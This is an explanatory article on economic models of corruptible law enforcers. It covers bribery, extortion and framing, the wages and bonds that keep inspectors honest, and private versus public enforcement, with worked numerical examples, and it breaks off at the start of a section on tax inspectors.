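# Economic models of enforcers who can be bribed: pay, monitoring, collusion and the design of a global security body

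## What is a corruptible enforcer, and how do economists model one?

Laws, treaties and company rules depend on enforcers, such as police officers, tax auditors, building inspectors and arms inspectors, to notice breaches and hold those responsible to account. Enforcers learn things their employers do not know, and some of the people they catch would pay well to keep the employer from finding out. An enforcer is corruptible if he or she can profit from that position by hiding a real breach or inventing a false one. Economists have modelled the problem since the 1970s, mostly with the tools they apply to any job in which the employer cannot see what the employee does.

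The principal is the party that enforcers act for and that sets their rewards and penalties. It may be a government, a firm's shareholders or a group of states that have signed a treaty. An enforcer is anyone who detects or punishes breaches of a rule for the principal. A monitor is an enforcer who observes others and reports on them (many papers say supervisor, inspector or auditor). The principal faces moral hazard, the problem of motivating someone whose actions one cannot fully observe. An inspector who returns from a plant with a clean report may have found nothing, may not have looked, or may have found a breach and taken a bribe not to report it.

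### The honest enforcer in deterrence theory

The modern economics of law enforcement began by leaving this difficulty out. Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, an essay that first appeared in 1968, asked how many resources and how much punishment a society should spend on enforcing its laws. In Becker's account a person commits an offence if its expected benefit exceeds what the same time and effort would bring elsewhere. Two quantities then govern crime: the probability p of conviction and the punishment f that follows. Society chooses them to minimise a loss,

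L = D(O) + C(p, O) + s·p·f·O

where O is the number of offences, D is the harm they do net of what offenders gain, and C is the cost of catching and convicting people. The last term is the cost to society of carrying out the punishments. For fines s is about zero, because a fine only moves money from one person to another; for prison it is above one.

Police and judges appear only in C, as an input like equipment. Higher police wages make a conviction more expensive, fingerprinting and wiretaps make it cheaper, and more spending raises p. Police and judges make no decisions in the model, which was a reasonable simplification given what Becker wanted to know. He mentions bribery once, in passing, as something richer offenders might spend money on to stay out of prison.

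The best-known result of this theory is that, if offenders care only about the expected fine, the state should raise the fine to the limit of what offenders own and spend less on detection. Polinsky and Shavell (1998) give the arithmetic in *Public Enforcement of Law*. A $4,000 fine with a 25% chance of detection gives an expected fine of $1,000. A $10,000 fine with a 10% chance of detection gives the same expected fine and needs fewer police.

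If a police officer can take bribes, the fine is the most an offender would pay the officer not to report the offence. Under the cheaper policy, that limit rises from $4,000 to $10,000. *Corruption and optimal law enforcement* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2001) adds bribery to the theory and gives an example in which the fine is $10,000, the probability of detection is 0.11 and the enforcer can bargain for a bribe of 70% of the fine. Offenders who are caught pay $7,000, so bribery alone reduces the expected payment for committing the offence from $1,100 to $770. The state cannot make up the difference by raising the fine, because it already equals the offender's entire wealth.

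Decades after Becker's essay, Dharmapala, Garoupa and McAdams (2015) still found, in *Punitive Police?*, that economists outside the literature on corruption had given little attention to enforcers' own incentives. They quote David Friedman's complaint that the orthodox theory treats police, courts and legislature "as a philosopher-king, with imperfect information but only the best of motives". The earliest exception they name is Becker and Stigler's *Law Enforcement, Malfeasance, and Compensation of Enforcers* (1974), which is about the pay that would make an enforcer refuse bribes.

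### What a corrupt enforcer can do

Polinsky and Shavell distinguish bribery from two other abuses, extortion and framing. In bribery, the enforcer takes payment to hide a real breach. In extortion, the enforcer takes payment for not inventing a breach, and in framing, the enforcer reports the invented breach. People would normally also call it extortion if an inspector demanded money from a guilty owner, but here the word covers only threats against the innocent. This narrower usage is useful because bribery reduces what the guilty pay, extortion increases what the innocent pay, and a remedy for one can make the other worse.

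The type of evidence determines which of these an enforcer can commit. Baliga (1999), in *Monitoring and Collusion with “Soft” Information*, distinguishes between hard and soft evidence, as do models throughout the field. A monitor can hide hard evidence but cannot forge it, as with a sealed sample that a second laboratory can test. Soft evidence is only the monitor's word. If the principal accepts only hard evidence, an inspector can still take a bribe to lose the sample but cannot frame anyone.

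People can easily mistake soft evidence for hard evidence. Baliga cites an example from Melville Dalton's 1959 study of managers, in which a chemical solution was running at about three times its ideal strength and twice the expected flow. The plant's chemists sampled it at regular intervals and recorded every point as meeting the laboratory's ideal. Their reports looked like measurements, but anyone who used them had only the chemists' word for the results.

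### A plant, an inspector and a bribe

Much of the later argument uses a small example. A plant owner is running a forbidden activity. An inspector visits and finds hard evidence of it with probability 0.25. If the inspector reports the evidence, the owner loses 100 (say, in thousands of dollars).

The owner can offer a bribe instead. Secret payments lose value because they go through intermediaries or take the form of gifts and favours that the inspector would not have bought at that price. In this example a fifth of the value is lost, so a bribe that costs the owner 100 is worth only 80 to the inspector. In Baliga's notation, the watched party pays t and the monitor receives k times t, with k here equal to 0.8. Corruption comes to light with probability 0.05.

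Suppose the inspector earns a flat salary, the same whatever the report says, and that nothing happens to anyone whose corruption comes to light. Once the inspector has found the evidence, the two of them face these outcomes:

| | Owner | Inspector |
|---|---|---|
| Inspector reports | loses 100 | salary |
| Owner pays a bribe of b | loses b | salary + 0.8b |
| Owner pays a bribe of 50 | loses 50 | salary + 40 |

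Any bribe above 0 and below 100 leaves both the owner and the inspector better off than a report would. With a bribe of 50, the owner saves 50, the inspector gains 40, and 10 is lost. So every discovery ends in a bribe, and the principal receives a clean report from every visit, including the quarter in which the inspector found a violation. Polinsky and Shavell prove the same result for any fine when the state neither penalises corruption nor rewards honest reports.

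The 0.05 chance of exposure does not deter bribery, because exposure has no consequences. Even if an exposed owner had to pay the original 100 on top of the bribe, the owner's expected cost of bribing would be only b + 5, and every bribe below 95 would still suit both sides.

The bribe falls between 0 and 100, depending on the bargaining power of the owner and the inspector. If they are evenly matched, it is 50, and the expected cost of running the forbidden activity drops from 25 per visit (0.25 × 100) to 12.5. For an ordinary regulation, this means deterrence falls by half. The damage is worse if the principal wanted the report in order to shut the activity down, because any bribe, even the full 100, lets the activity continue and leaves the principal with nothing.

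*Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (Tirole, 1985) is an early version of the standard three-tier model of principal, supervisor and agent. It shows that a flat salary is enough for honest reporting as long as the principal can observe every payment between the supervisor and the agent. The supervisor earns the same whatever the report says, and so has no reason to lie. If payments can be hidden, however, a small bribe is enough to buy a false report, because the supervisor gains nothing by telling the truth. Economists call this kind of secret agreement between a monitor and others a side contract.

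*Incentives in Hierarchies* (Mookherjee, 2009) describes earlier models, from the late 1970s onwards, in which supervisors may be lazy, and so need supervisors of their own, but always report their findings truthfully. Laziness and dishonesty call for different remedies. Closer supervision can make an inspector visit more plants, but in the example above, each additional discovery leads to another bribe.

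### Making honesty worth it

The principal wants a scheme under which the inspector does at least as well by reporting as by staying silent. Economists write such a requirement as an inequality and call it an incentive constraint. With flat pay and no penalties the constraint is

salary ≥ salary + 0.8b

which fails for every positive bribe. To satisfy it the principal has to put something on the other side of the scale. The usual candidate is a stake, the value an enforcer loses if caught and dismissed or fined. The expected loss, which is the stake multiplied by the chance of being caught, must then be at least as large as the best bribe on offer is worth to the inspector. In the example that bribe is worth 80, since the owner will pay up to 100.

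The job itself can give an inspector something to lose. People accept a post only if it leaves them at least as well off as their best alternative (the participation constraint), and anything they earn above that alternative is a rent. An inspector who could immediately earn as much elsewhere loses nothing if dismissed, but one who earns a rent loses more the longer they expected to keep the post. Becker and Stigler set out to calculate how much rent is enough to keep an inspector honest.

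Fines are the other obvious source, but limited liability caps them, since nobody can pay more than they own. Becker cites a study in which about half of those convicted of misdemeanours could not pay their fines. If an inspector has modest savings and is offered a large bribe, any fine the principal can collect may be too small to deter them.

The incentive constraint describes one person's choice, but a bribe involves both an inspector and an owner. The standard tool for predicting what several people will do is the Nash equilibrium, which is a set of strategies, one for each party, such that nobody can gain by changing only their own. In the flat-pay example, a bribe of 50 is an equilibrium. If the inspector plans to accept 50 or more and to report otherwise, an owner who offers less is reported and loses 100, while an owner who offers more pays more than necessary. The inspector would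 lose 40 by refusing the bribe.

Honesty is also a Nash equilibrium. If the owner offers nothing and the inspector intends to refuse any bribe, neither gains by changing course alone. But the two can talk, and together they gain by switching to the bribe. Economists who study collusion therefore use a stricter test than Nash equilibrium. They call a scheme collusion-proof only if no side contract would make its parties better off than honest reporting. Paying the inspector a flat salary is not collusion-proof, even though honesty is a Nash equilibrium under it.

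### What the models take for granted

Most of these models share a few assumptions, which later sections test. The first is that enforcers are self-interested. The inspector in the example cares only about money, though real enforcers often have other motives. Dharmapala and colleagues start from experiments in which some people spend their own money to punish a wrongdoer, and argue that police work attracts such people. They will accept lower wages, and they are less likely to take a bribe from the guilty because that would mean letting the culprit go. However, they tend to be overzealous, and giving them more to lose from taking bribes does not prevent that.

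Most of the models also assume risk neutrality, which means that a 5% chance of losing 1,000 matters exactly as much as a certain loss of 50. This assumption keeps the algebra simple, but it is doubtful as a description of how people behave. Becker read American data on seven kinds of felony as a sign that offenders like risk, because crime usually responded more to the probability of conviction than to the length of the sentence. Tirole, by contrast, assumed a risk-averse supervisor. Attitudes to risk matter when designing penalties, because a small chance of a very large loss should deter a risk-averse inspector more than the risk-neutral formula implies, and deter one who likes risk less.

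Another assumption is that side contracts bind, even though no court enforces a bribe. After taking 50, the inspector could come back and ask for 50 more, and an owner who expects this will not pay the first time. Polinsky and Shavell acknowledge the objection but reply that the inspector can hand over the evidence or agree never to collect it, and that an inspector who hopes for further bribes has a reputation to protect. They also set aside misjudgement, as when an inspector overestimates the owner's wealth and holds out for a sum the owner would never pay. Some real deals must fail for such reasons, so it is best to treat a bribe after every discovery as the worst case a principal should plan for.

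The 0.05 chance of getting caught also assumes that somebody will discover the corruption. The example doesn't specify who that is, or why the owner and the inspector could not pay them as well. In effect, it still relies on Becker's honest enforcer, now one level up. The Roman poet Juvenal asked who will guard the guards themselves, and the economist Leonid Hurwicz later took up the question in the language of game theory. Without an answer, the modeller has to assume the probability of getting caught, and a principal who relies on that number is trusting whoever is supposed to detect the corruption.

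## How much must an enforcer be paid to refuse bribes?

Becker and Stigler's formula for the pay that keeps an enforcer honest uses only the size of the bribe, the chance of detection, and the enforcer's pay in this job and in the next best one. The idea of paying people more because they must be trusted is much older, and Rasmusen (1992) traces it to Adam Smith. Becker and Stigler worked out how much more to pay and how the principal could recover the extra money.

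### The stake that defeats one bribe

Suppose the inspector at the plant has found hard evidence and the owner offers a bribe of 75. A fifth of that is lost in the transfer, so the bribe is worth b = 60 to the inspector. The bribe is discovered with probability p = 0.05. If it is, the principal dismisses the inspector, who loses a stake X, which consists of the job's rent (including any pension) plus any deposit the inspector has paid.

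The required stake depends on what happens to the bribe money. If a dismissed inspector keeps it, taking the bribe brings in 60 for certain and costs X with probability 0.05. Refusing is at least as good when

pX ≥ b, that is, X ≥ b/p

which comes to 60/0.05 = 1,200. If the principal confiscates the bribe, the inspector enjoys it only when nobody finds out, and the condition becomes

pX ≥ (1 − p)b, that is, X ≥ b(1 − p)/p

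or 60 × 0.95/0.05 = 1,140. The two answers differ by exactly 60, because confiscation is itself a fine of 60, and the job has to supply only the rest.

Becker and Stigler use the version with confiscation. The economist Ben Olken, in *Corruption Lecture*, a set of slides for a course at MIT, writes their condition as the wage w that leaves an enforcer indifferent between honesty and corruption:

w = pv + (1 − p)(b + w)

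An honest enforcer earns w. One who takes a bribe b keeps both the wage and the bribe if undetected, but earns only v, the wage elsewhere, if detected, which happens with probability p. The two expected incomes are equal when the wage premium is w − v = b(1 − p)/p, as above. Bowles (1998), in *Corruption*, derives the same expression for an official who must repay the bribe and pay a court fine, with the fine in place of the lost premium.

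The stake is very sensitive to the chance of detection:

| Chance of detection | Stake if the enforcer keeps the bribe | Stake if the enforcer forfeits it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 6,000 | 5,940 |
| 0.05 | 1,200 | 1,140 |
| 0.25 | 240 | 180 |
| 0.50 | 120 | 60 |

If the figures are in thousands of dollars and the inspector could earn $50,000 elsewhere, a one-year appointment would have to pay $1.19 million to make a single $60,000 bribe unattractive.

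The table also treats the chance of detection as fixed, although in a real agency it may depend on how many colleagues are corrupt. Olken gives a simple version in which the chance of detection equals the share of honest officials. With a bribe of 60 and a stake of 60, each official prefers to be honest if fewer than half of the officials are corrupt, and prefers to take bribes if more than half are. The same pay can therefore sustain either an honest agency or a thoroughly corrupt one, and a temporary pay rise or crackdown that brings the corrupt share below half can have a permanent effect.

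### Spreading the stake over a career

An inspector who expects to stay in the job has future pay to lose as well as this year's, so the salary needed to deter bribery is less than $1.19 million a year. Becker and Stigler find the cheapest pay schedule by backward induction, solving the last year first and then working back to the beginning.

With an interest rate of 5% and the stake of 1,140, an inspector's pay and pension in the last year before retirement must together exceed the outside wage by the full 1,140, because the inspector has no later salary to lose. One year earlier, an inspector caught taking a bribe would also forfeit that 1,140, which is worth 1,140/1.05 = 1,086 a year in advance. That year's premium over the outside wage therefore needs to be only the remaining 54. The same calculation applies to the year before that, since the next year's 54 and the final 1,140 are again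 worth 1,086 in advance. The premium is 54 in every year before the last.

The inspector then earns 104 a year where the outside wage is 50, and collects most of the final 1,140 as a pension on retirement. The pension is necessary because without it, an inspector in the last year would risk only the premium of 54, an expected loss of 2.7, for an expected gain of 57. A principal who pays good salaries but cannot take away a pension should therefore expect inspectors who are about to leave to take bribes.

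On the first day, this job is worth 1,140 more than any other the inspector could get. Becker and Stigler propose that the principal charge that sum as an entry fee. The fee works as a bond. The inspector deposits 1,140, receives the interest as a salary premium, and gets the deposit back as a pension. (A premium of 54 at the start of a year is worth 57 at the end, which is 5% of 1,140.) Over a whole career, the inspector earns no more than elsewhere and the principal pays no more than the market rate, but the inspector has 1,140 to lose on every working day.

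If the enforcer funds the stake through an entry fee, the principal has no reason to keep it small. Olken points out that the principal could then deter corruption at almost no cost by making audits extremely rare and the fee correspondingly huge. This is Becker's argument for maximal fines, applied to enforcers instead of offenders, and it has the same weakness. If the probability of detection were one in a thousand, the fee would be about $60 million. Few inspectors have that much, and a government holding such deposits would be tempted to dismiss honest officials and resell their posts.

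### When there is no bond

If the principal cannot charge a fee, the inspector keeps the rent and the principal bears the cost. Economists call such pay an efficiency wage, which is a wage above the going rate that an employer offers because people who fear losing it behave better.

The standard model is about laziness. Shapiro and Stiglitz (1984), in *Equilibrium Unemployment as a Worker Discipline Device*, consider workers who save themselves an effort e by shirking and whose employers catch them at a rate q. Workers do their jobs only if q times the difference between having the job and losing it is at least e, so the difference must be at least e/q. This is the stake condition again. Shapiro and Stiglitz added an account of what makes losing a job costly. Each firm tries to prevent shirking by paying more than the others, which they cannot all do. But as they all raise wages they hire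 fewer people, and the resulting unemployment gives workers something to fear. The wage that prevents shirking is

w ≥ w̄ + e + (e/q)(s/u + r)

where w̄ is the unemployment benefit, s the rate at which workers leave for unrelated reasons, u the unemployment rate and r the interest rate. As unemployment approaches zero, the required wage grows without limit.

An enforcement agency usually has an advantage over the firms in this model, because an inspector dismissed for bribery is unlikely to find another job as an inspector. If a dismissed inspector earns the ordinary outside wage from then on, the same reasoning gives a premium of (b/q)(r + s). Suppose an inspector is offered bribes worth 60 a year (b) and keeps them even if caught, and the detection rate is 0.05 a year (q). With 5% interest (r) and 5% annual turnover (s), the premium is 1,200 × 0.10 = 120 a year, which brings the salary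 to 170 if the outside wage is 50. Shorter postings raise the premium, because inspectors who will soon leave anyway have less to lose from dismissal. If turnover is 20%, so that inspectors stay five years on average, the premium is 300.

Paying low salaries at first and high ones later only partly works as a way for the principal to avoid the rent, as Akerlof and Katz (1989) show in *Workers' Trust Funds and the Logic of Wage Profiles*. They treat deferred pay as a trust fund that the worker forfeits on dismissal. The fund starts empty, and the inspector would take bribes until it reached the required stake. Even if the inspector with an outside wage of 50 left the whole salary in the fund, without interest, it would take 24 years to reach 1,200. In their model, where wrongdoers keep the gain, the cheapest way to get honest work from the start without a bond is to promise the full stake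 on top of the market wage, payable at retirement.

Akerlof and Katz suggest that the employer can get round the problem by putting new recruits in jobs that are easy to check and moving them to positions of trust once they have enough to lose. An agency could do this only if it had enough routine work to keep new recruits out of unsupervised inspections. Akerlof and Katz also note that the premium may be unnecessary if dismissal carries a heavy stigma or forces a costly move.

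### Why employers rarely ask for bonds

In theory a bond is better than an efficiency wage, because it gives the enforcer as much to lose and costs the principal nothing. Yet employers hardly ever ask for one. *Employee Crime and the Monitoring Puzzle* (Dickens, Katz and colleagues, 1989) tries to explain why. In its basic model the wrongdoer keeps the gain, so the bond must be at least the gain divided by p, the probability of detection, and a firm that can demand such bonds should spend nothing on monitoring its staff. In the 1980s, however, about 7% of American private-sector workers outside farming were supervisors or inspectors, and businesses spent some $12 billion a year on security. Employees still stole an estimated $15 billion to $56 billion a year.

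Workers' limited wealth explains why their bonds would be too small for the purpose, but not why employers don't collect small ones. Dickens and colleagues argue that a firm limited only by its workers' savings would take whatever they had, or pay nothing for the first few months, and firms seldom do either. Limited wealth still matters a good deal for enforcers. The inspector's bond of 1,140 is nearly 23 years of outside pay. If the inspector can deposit only 100, the principal has to provide the other 1,040 as rent.

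Another possible obstacle is that a firm holding a worker's bond can gain by inventing misconduct. Sending forfeited bonds to charity does not solve this, because the employer can still use the threat of forfeiture to extract favours. But Dickens and colleagues doubt that this problem stops most firms from requiring bonds. If it did, large firms with reputations to protect could collect bigger bonds and pay lower wages than small firms, but they pay higher wages. Dickens and colleagues also doubt that firms avoid bonds mainly to protect innocent workers from false accusations. If that were the main reason, workers should welcome more accurate monitoring, but many strenuously opposed monitoring by computer.

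English and American courts refuse to enforce a contract term that makes someone pay far more than the damage done, but a bond meant to deter bribery has to be far larger than the damage when detection is unlikely. Courts do allow a firm to dismiss a dishonest worker, even if the worker loses much more than the firm did, because the firm has a legitimate interest in not employing that person. Pensions fall between the two. American law forces private employers to make pension rights permanent after some years of service, which reduces what a worker can lose by being caught. English law, as Bowles describes it, allows a public official to lose pension rights for a repeated corruption offence.

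Dickens and colleagues suspect that fairness matters most. Managers are reluctant to impose a punishment that seems out of proportion, and honest recruits who are asked for a large bond may infer that the employer expects them to steal. If they respond by working less willingly, the firm may lose more than the bond saves. Dickens and colleagues base this judgement on personnel practice and surveys, and did not measure the effect of fairness against the other effects. Fairness does explain why even small bonds are absent, which a lack of money cannot explain.

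Without adequate bonds, an employer has to pay more, watch more closely or put up with some misconduct. Firms do all three.

### Paying little and accepting bribes

Rasmusen quotes an adviser on employee theft who told his clients to pay a good wage and found that some "prefer to accept the existing rate of theft". Governments can reason the same way. In *Taxes and Bribery*, Besley and McLaren (1993) compare three ways of paying tax inspectors when some candidates are honest by nature, others are not, and the government cannot tell them apart. An efficiency wage is high enough to deter bribery. A reservation wage only matches what an inspector could earn elsewhere, so both kinds of people apply and the dishonest ones take bribes. The lowest, which they call a capitulation wage, attracts only people who expect to live on bribes.

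An invented case shows how the lowest wage can be the best choice. Suppose an honest inspector brings in 140 a year in tax and a corrupt one brings in 60, because a taxpayer pays a bribe of 75 to save 80 in tax. The inspector receives 60 of the bribe. The outside wage is 50 and the efficiency wage is 170, as calculated above.

| Pay | Who takes the job | Annual revenue less pay |
|---|---|---|
| 170 (efficiency) | both kinds, and nobody takes bribes | 140 − 170 = −30 |
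| 50 (reservation) | both kinds, and the dishonest take bribes | from 10 if all are dishonest to 90 if all are honest |
| 10 (capitulation) | only the dishonest | 60 − 10 = 50 |

In this example, the government loses money by paying inspectors enough to keep them honest. It does best with the reservation wage if more than half of the candidates are honest, and with the capitulation wage if fewer are. A detection rate of 0.5 a year would reverse this result by reducing the premium from 120 to 12, so that the efficiency wage would leave the government with 78. The efficiency wage would then be better than the capitulation wage as long as the additional detection cost less than 28 per inspector.

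*Taxes and Bribery* gives the exact conditions under which each wage yields the most revenue after administrative costs. *Bribes and Bureaucracy Size* (2022) extends the comparison to a government that also chooses how much to monitor, and the best policy again depends on the share of dishonest candidates. When that share is high, the government pays as little as it can, hardly monitors and lets everyone take bribes. When it is lower, the government pays the reservation wage and monitors enough to eliminate most corruption.

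The analysis so far counts only money. A treasury can weigh savings on wages against lost tax because both affect the same budget. At the plant, the principal wants the forbidden activity to stop, so an inspector who takes bribes is worth nothing, however low the wage. The argument for capitulation is therefore strongest in tax collection and weakest in safety enforcement, where the damage from a breach can far exceed the cost of any salary.

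### Paying enforcers by results

Becker and Stigler also made a more radical proposal: let private individuals and firms enforce the law and keep the fines. As Landes and Posner (1974) describe the scheme in *The Private Enforcement of Law*, anyone could investigate an offence and prosecute the offender. An enforcer who won the case would collect the whole fine, and one who lost would pay the defendant's legal expenses. England had a similar system for centuries, with bounties for convictions and fines divided between the Crown and the enforcer, but gave it up during the nineteenth century.

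The attraction is that bribery loses its point. If the plant inspector could keep the owner's 100, no bribe would tempt him, because the owner would offer at most 100 and a fifth of that would disappear. Even where nothing gets lost on the way, an owner would have to pay the enforcer the full fine to buy silence, so the offence would cost just as much. The principal needs no stake, no pension and no audit of the inspector. (A payment for each conviction does give enforcers a reason to frame people.)

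Landes and Posner replied that private enforcers would do the wrong amount of enforcement, usually too much. In deterrence theory, the state sets a high fine so that it can spend less on detection. But a private enforcer earns the fine, so a higher fine gives it a reason to catch more people. New enforcers enter the business as long as a conviction brings in more than it costs, until total spending equals total fines. Spending per offence then equals the expected fine.

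Suppose that $200 of detective work per offence gives a 10% chance of conviction, and that the chance doubles whenever spending quadruples. A state that wants an expected fine of $1,000 can set the fine at $10,000 and spend the $200. With the same fine, private enforcers would keep entering until they spent $5,000 per offence and convicted half of all offenders, which would raise the expected fine to $5,000. The state could bring the expected fine back to $1,000 by lowering the fine to about $4,470. Private enforcers would then convict 22% of offenders and spend $1,000 per offence, five times what the state would spend for the same deterrence.

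The problem disappears where detection is nearly certain. The victim of a broken contract knows who broke it, so a high fine is unnecessary and nobody wastes money on a search. Landes and Posner observe that the legal system leaves contracts and accidents mostly to private lawsuits, while public agencies deal with crimes that offenders can conceal. Public agencies can also ignore harmless breaches of a badly drafted rule, whereas private enforcers would pursue every profitable breach. Under a first-come, first-served rule, offenders could also report themselves. In one of Landes and Posner's examples, a thief takes $10 at a time and faces a 1% chance of a $1,000 penalty. If he can turn himself in just before capture and collect the penalty as his own reward, he returns only the $10 from that theft, and his expected punishment per theft drops from $10 to 10 cents.

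A private enforcer with a monopoly would enforce less than competing firms, because it would recognise that deterring offenders reduces its own income. Landes and Posner still expected too much enforcement in that case, but later work suggests there may be too little. Buechel and Muehlheusser (2016), in *Black Sheep or Scapegoats*, build on Polinsky's 1980 argument that enforcers whose income comes from fines may refuse to monitor intensively, since strong deterrence would leave them with few people to fine.

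Landes and Posner compared private enforcers with an ideal public agency. Real agencies have failings too, including bribery, so they did not conclude that public enforcement is better. But the state cannot easily correct the private scheme. In the example, it could restore the ideal 10% chance of conviction by keeping the fine at $10,000 and taxing away $8,000 of it, because enforcers who received $2,000 per conviction would spend $200 per offence. However, an offender facing a $10,000 fine and an enforcer expecting $2,000 would both gain from a $5,000 bribe. Letting any enforcer prosecute would make the bribe less attractive, because it would silence only one of them, but this would not help if that enforcer held all the evidence. Such an enforcer is as easy to bribe as a salaried inspector and needs a stake for the same reason.

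## What changes when enforcers can extort and frame the innocent?

A reward for each reported violation stops an inspector from taking bribes if it is worth at least as much as the best bribe on offer. In the plant example that bribe is worth 80 to the inspector, so a reward of 80 is enough. This works well if the principal accepts only hard evidence, but if the principal takes the inspector's word, the inspector can also earn 80 by reporting a violation at a plant that has none.

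To prevent that, the principal has to punish false reports. Suppose a false report comes to light with probability 0.05, and the inspector then returns the reward and loses a further sum F. Framing does not pay if

0.05F ≥ 0.95 × 80, that is, F ≥ 1,520

which is exactly the Becker–Stigler stake for a bribe worth 80. The reward has replaced one temptation with another of the same size, so it helps only if invented violations are easier to discover than hidden ones. They may be, since a framed owner has every reason to complain, while both parties to a bribe want to keep it quiet.

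### How extortion weakens deterrence

Polinsky and Shavell put bribery, extortion and framing into one model. An enforcer detects an offender with probability p, and a reported offender pays a fine f. To avoid being reported, the offender pays the enforcer a bribe of λf, where λ is the enforcer's bargaining power, between 0 and 1. An enforcer has the opportunity to frame an innocent person with probability θp, where θ is also between 0 and 1. Innocent people would face the same fine if framed, so they also pay λf to avoid it.

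A person who would gain g from the offence can expect g − pλf from committing it and −θpλf from staying innocent. That person offends if

g > pλf − θpλf = (1 − θ)pλf

The right-hand side is the deterrence threshold, and people whose gain is below it obey the law. With honest enforcers, the threshold would be pf. Bribery multiplies it by λ, because the guilty pay less. Extortion multiplies it by 1 − θ, because the innocent also pay, so they have less to lose by offending. If θ were 1, obeying the law would give no protection, and no fine could deter anyone.

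In Polinsky and Shavell's example, the offence causes $1,500 of harm and people's gains from it are spread evenly between 0 and $2,000. They count offenders' gains as part of social welfare, so ideally only people who gain more than $1,500 would offend. But detecting offenders with probability p costs $10,000p² per person, which makes that level of deterrence too expensive. With honest enforcers, the best policy is the one described earlier, a $10,000 fine and a detection probability of 0.11, so people offend if they gain more than $1,100.

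If the enforcers are corrupt, with λ = 0.7 and θ = 0.3, bribes of $7,000 lower the threshold to $770, as before. Innocent people also face a 0.033 probability of having to pay $7,000, an expected cost of $231, which lowers the threshold further, to $539. The share of people who offend rises from 45% to 73%. Enforcers don't frame anyone in this example, because the threat is enough to make people pay.

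### Choosing the reward

The state can respond by fining corruption and by paying enforcers a reward r for each offender they report. Suppose it discovers a bribe with probability 0.10, cancels the payment and fines both parties $10,000. A bribe saves the two of them the fine for the offence but costs them the reward and, on average, $2,000 in penalties. They gain from it only if

10,000 − r > 0.10 × 20,000

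so a reward of $8,000 stops bribery. Suppose also that the state discovers framing with probability 0.06, takes back the reward and fines the enforcer $10,000. Framing then pays if 0.94r exceeds $600, which means a reward above $638. At or below $638 an enforcer has no reason to carry out a threat to frame someone, so extortion stops too.

When the reward is between $638 and $8,000, enforcers take bribes from the guilty and extort the innocent. Polinsky and Shavell prove that the best reward is either the highest one that prevents framing or the lowest one that prevents bribery. Once the threat to frame is credible, a higher reward raises what both the guilty and the innocent pay, but the guilty pay more often, so deterrence improves until bribery stops. Beyond that point, a higher reward only increases what the innocent pay.

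The lower reward is better in this example. Enforcers still take bribes, now $7,546 each, but a detected offender expects to lose $7,791 once the risk of a penalty is included. The state also raises the probability of detection slightly, to 0.12.

| | Threshold | Share who offend | Welfare per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest enforcers | $1,100 | 45% | −$98 |
| Corrupt enforcers, no controls | $539 | 73% | −$289 |
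| Corrupt enforcers, best controls | $935 | 53% | −$175 |

The state could eliminate corruption by watching its enforcers closely enough. In the example, discovering either bribery or framing with probability q costs $1,000q². The cheapest monitoring that prevents both would cost about $172 per person and reduce welfare to about −$270. Monitoring under the best policy costs less than $14 per person.

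The higher reward is better if enforcers are weaker bargainers and rarely have a chance to frame anyone. With λ = 0.3 and θ = 0.1, bribes are small and so do more damage to deterrence, while few innocent people are at risk. The best reward is then $9,600. Nobody pays a bribe at that level, but innocent people whom an enforcer could frame pay $9,386 each to avoid being framed. The threshold is about $997, compared with $297 under uncontrolled corruption at the same rate of detection.

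These figures leave out other drawbacks of rewards. Polinsky and Shavell point out that a police officer who earns money for each offender may not help a colleague with a case, or may chase offenders whom someone else would have caught anyway. They think this partly explains why real enforcers seldom receive large rewards.

### Should the state punish extortion?

Polinsky and Shavell conclude that the state should impose the maximum fines for bribery and framing but should not punish extortion at all. The case with the $9,600 reward shows why. An innocent person who refuses to pay expects to lose $9,800, because the enforcer will frame them and the state discovers framing only 2% of the time. The enforcer expects to make $9,208 from framing, after allowing for the risk of a penalty, so both gain if the person pays the enforcer an amount between $9,208 and $9,800 instead.

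Suppose the state starts to fine extortion. If the expected fines total less than the $592 difference, the enforcer and the victim still make a deal, but the enforcer demands more to cover the risk. If they exceed $592, there is no deal and the enforcer frames the victim, who then expects to lose the full $9,800. The innocent person is worse off either way, so obeying the law becomes less attractive.

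This argument holds only if the enforcer really would frame someone who refused to pay, and the victim knows it. Some enforcers are bluffing, and a penalty for extortion would stop them without causing any framing. Opportunities for framing must also arise without effort. If an enforcer has to plant evidence or arrange a suspicious meeting first, a penalty for extortion makes that work less profitable. Polinsky and Shavell acknowledge both exceptions, and neither seems unusual. Their result is more convincing as advice that an agency should deter false reports before it punishes demands for money, because otherwise enforcers may carry out their threats.

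They also assume that the people who detect bribery and framing are honest. Without that assumption, the probabilities of 0.10 and 0.06 are no longer fixed, and false accusations can be passed up a chain of monitors.

### When a penalty for bribery increases pollution

In Polinsky and Shavell's model, the state pays directly for a probability of detection, but real inspectors decide how hard to look. Mookherjee and Png (1995), in *Corruptible Law Enforcers*, find that when an inspector monitors a factory's pollution, a higher penalty for corruption can increase pollution. Garoupa and Jellal (2002), in *Information, Corruption and Optimal Law Enforcement*, explain that this happens because the penalty makes monitoring less rewarding for the inspector.

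An invented version of the plant example shows the effect. A thorough visit finds a violation with probability 0.25 and a quick one with probability 0.05, but the thorough visit takes extra effort worth 7 to the inspector. With no penalty, the owner pays a bribe of 50, which is worth 40 to the inspector. The thorough visit therefore brings in an extra 0.20 × 40 = 8 on average, so the inspector chooses it. Now suppose the state adds a penalty that costs the inspector 20 per bribe on average. The inspector will no longer accept less than 25, and if the two again settle halfway between the lowest and highest acceptable bribes, the owner pays 62.5. That is worth 50 to the inspector, or 30 after the expected penalty. The thorough visit now brings in only an extra 6, so the inspector chooses the quick one. The owner's expected payment per visit drops from 12.5 to about 3.

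Mookherjee and Png find that bribes are an inefficient way to make an inspector work and that society should eliminate them. In the example, a reward of 35 for each report would make the thorough visit worthwhile if bribery were impossible. But as Polinsky and Shavell note, Mookherjee and Png consider only bribery and place no limit on fines. A state that doesn't have to worry about framing can set the reward as high as it likes, and with unlimited fines it can always make bribery unprofitable.

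Garoupa and Jellal question another of Polinsky and Shavell's results, that the fine for the original offence should be as high as possible. In their model, officers differ in how much they would suffer from being caught taking a bribe, and offenders cannot tell them apart. An offender therefore offers an amount that only some officers will accept. A higher fine makes offenders willing to offer more, so more officers accept, and the state has to spend more on detecting corruption. The state may do better with a lower fine for the offence and a higher one for bribing an officer. This cannot happen in Polinsky and Shavell's model, where bargaining over a bribe never fails.

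### Tax inspectors and the rich

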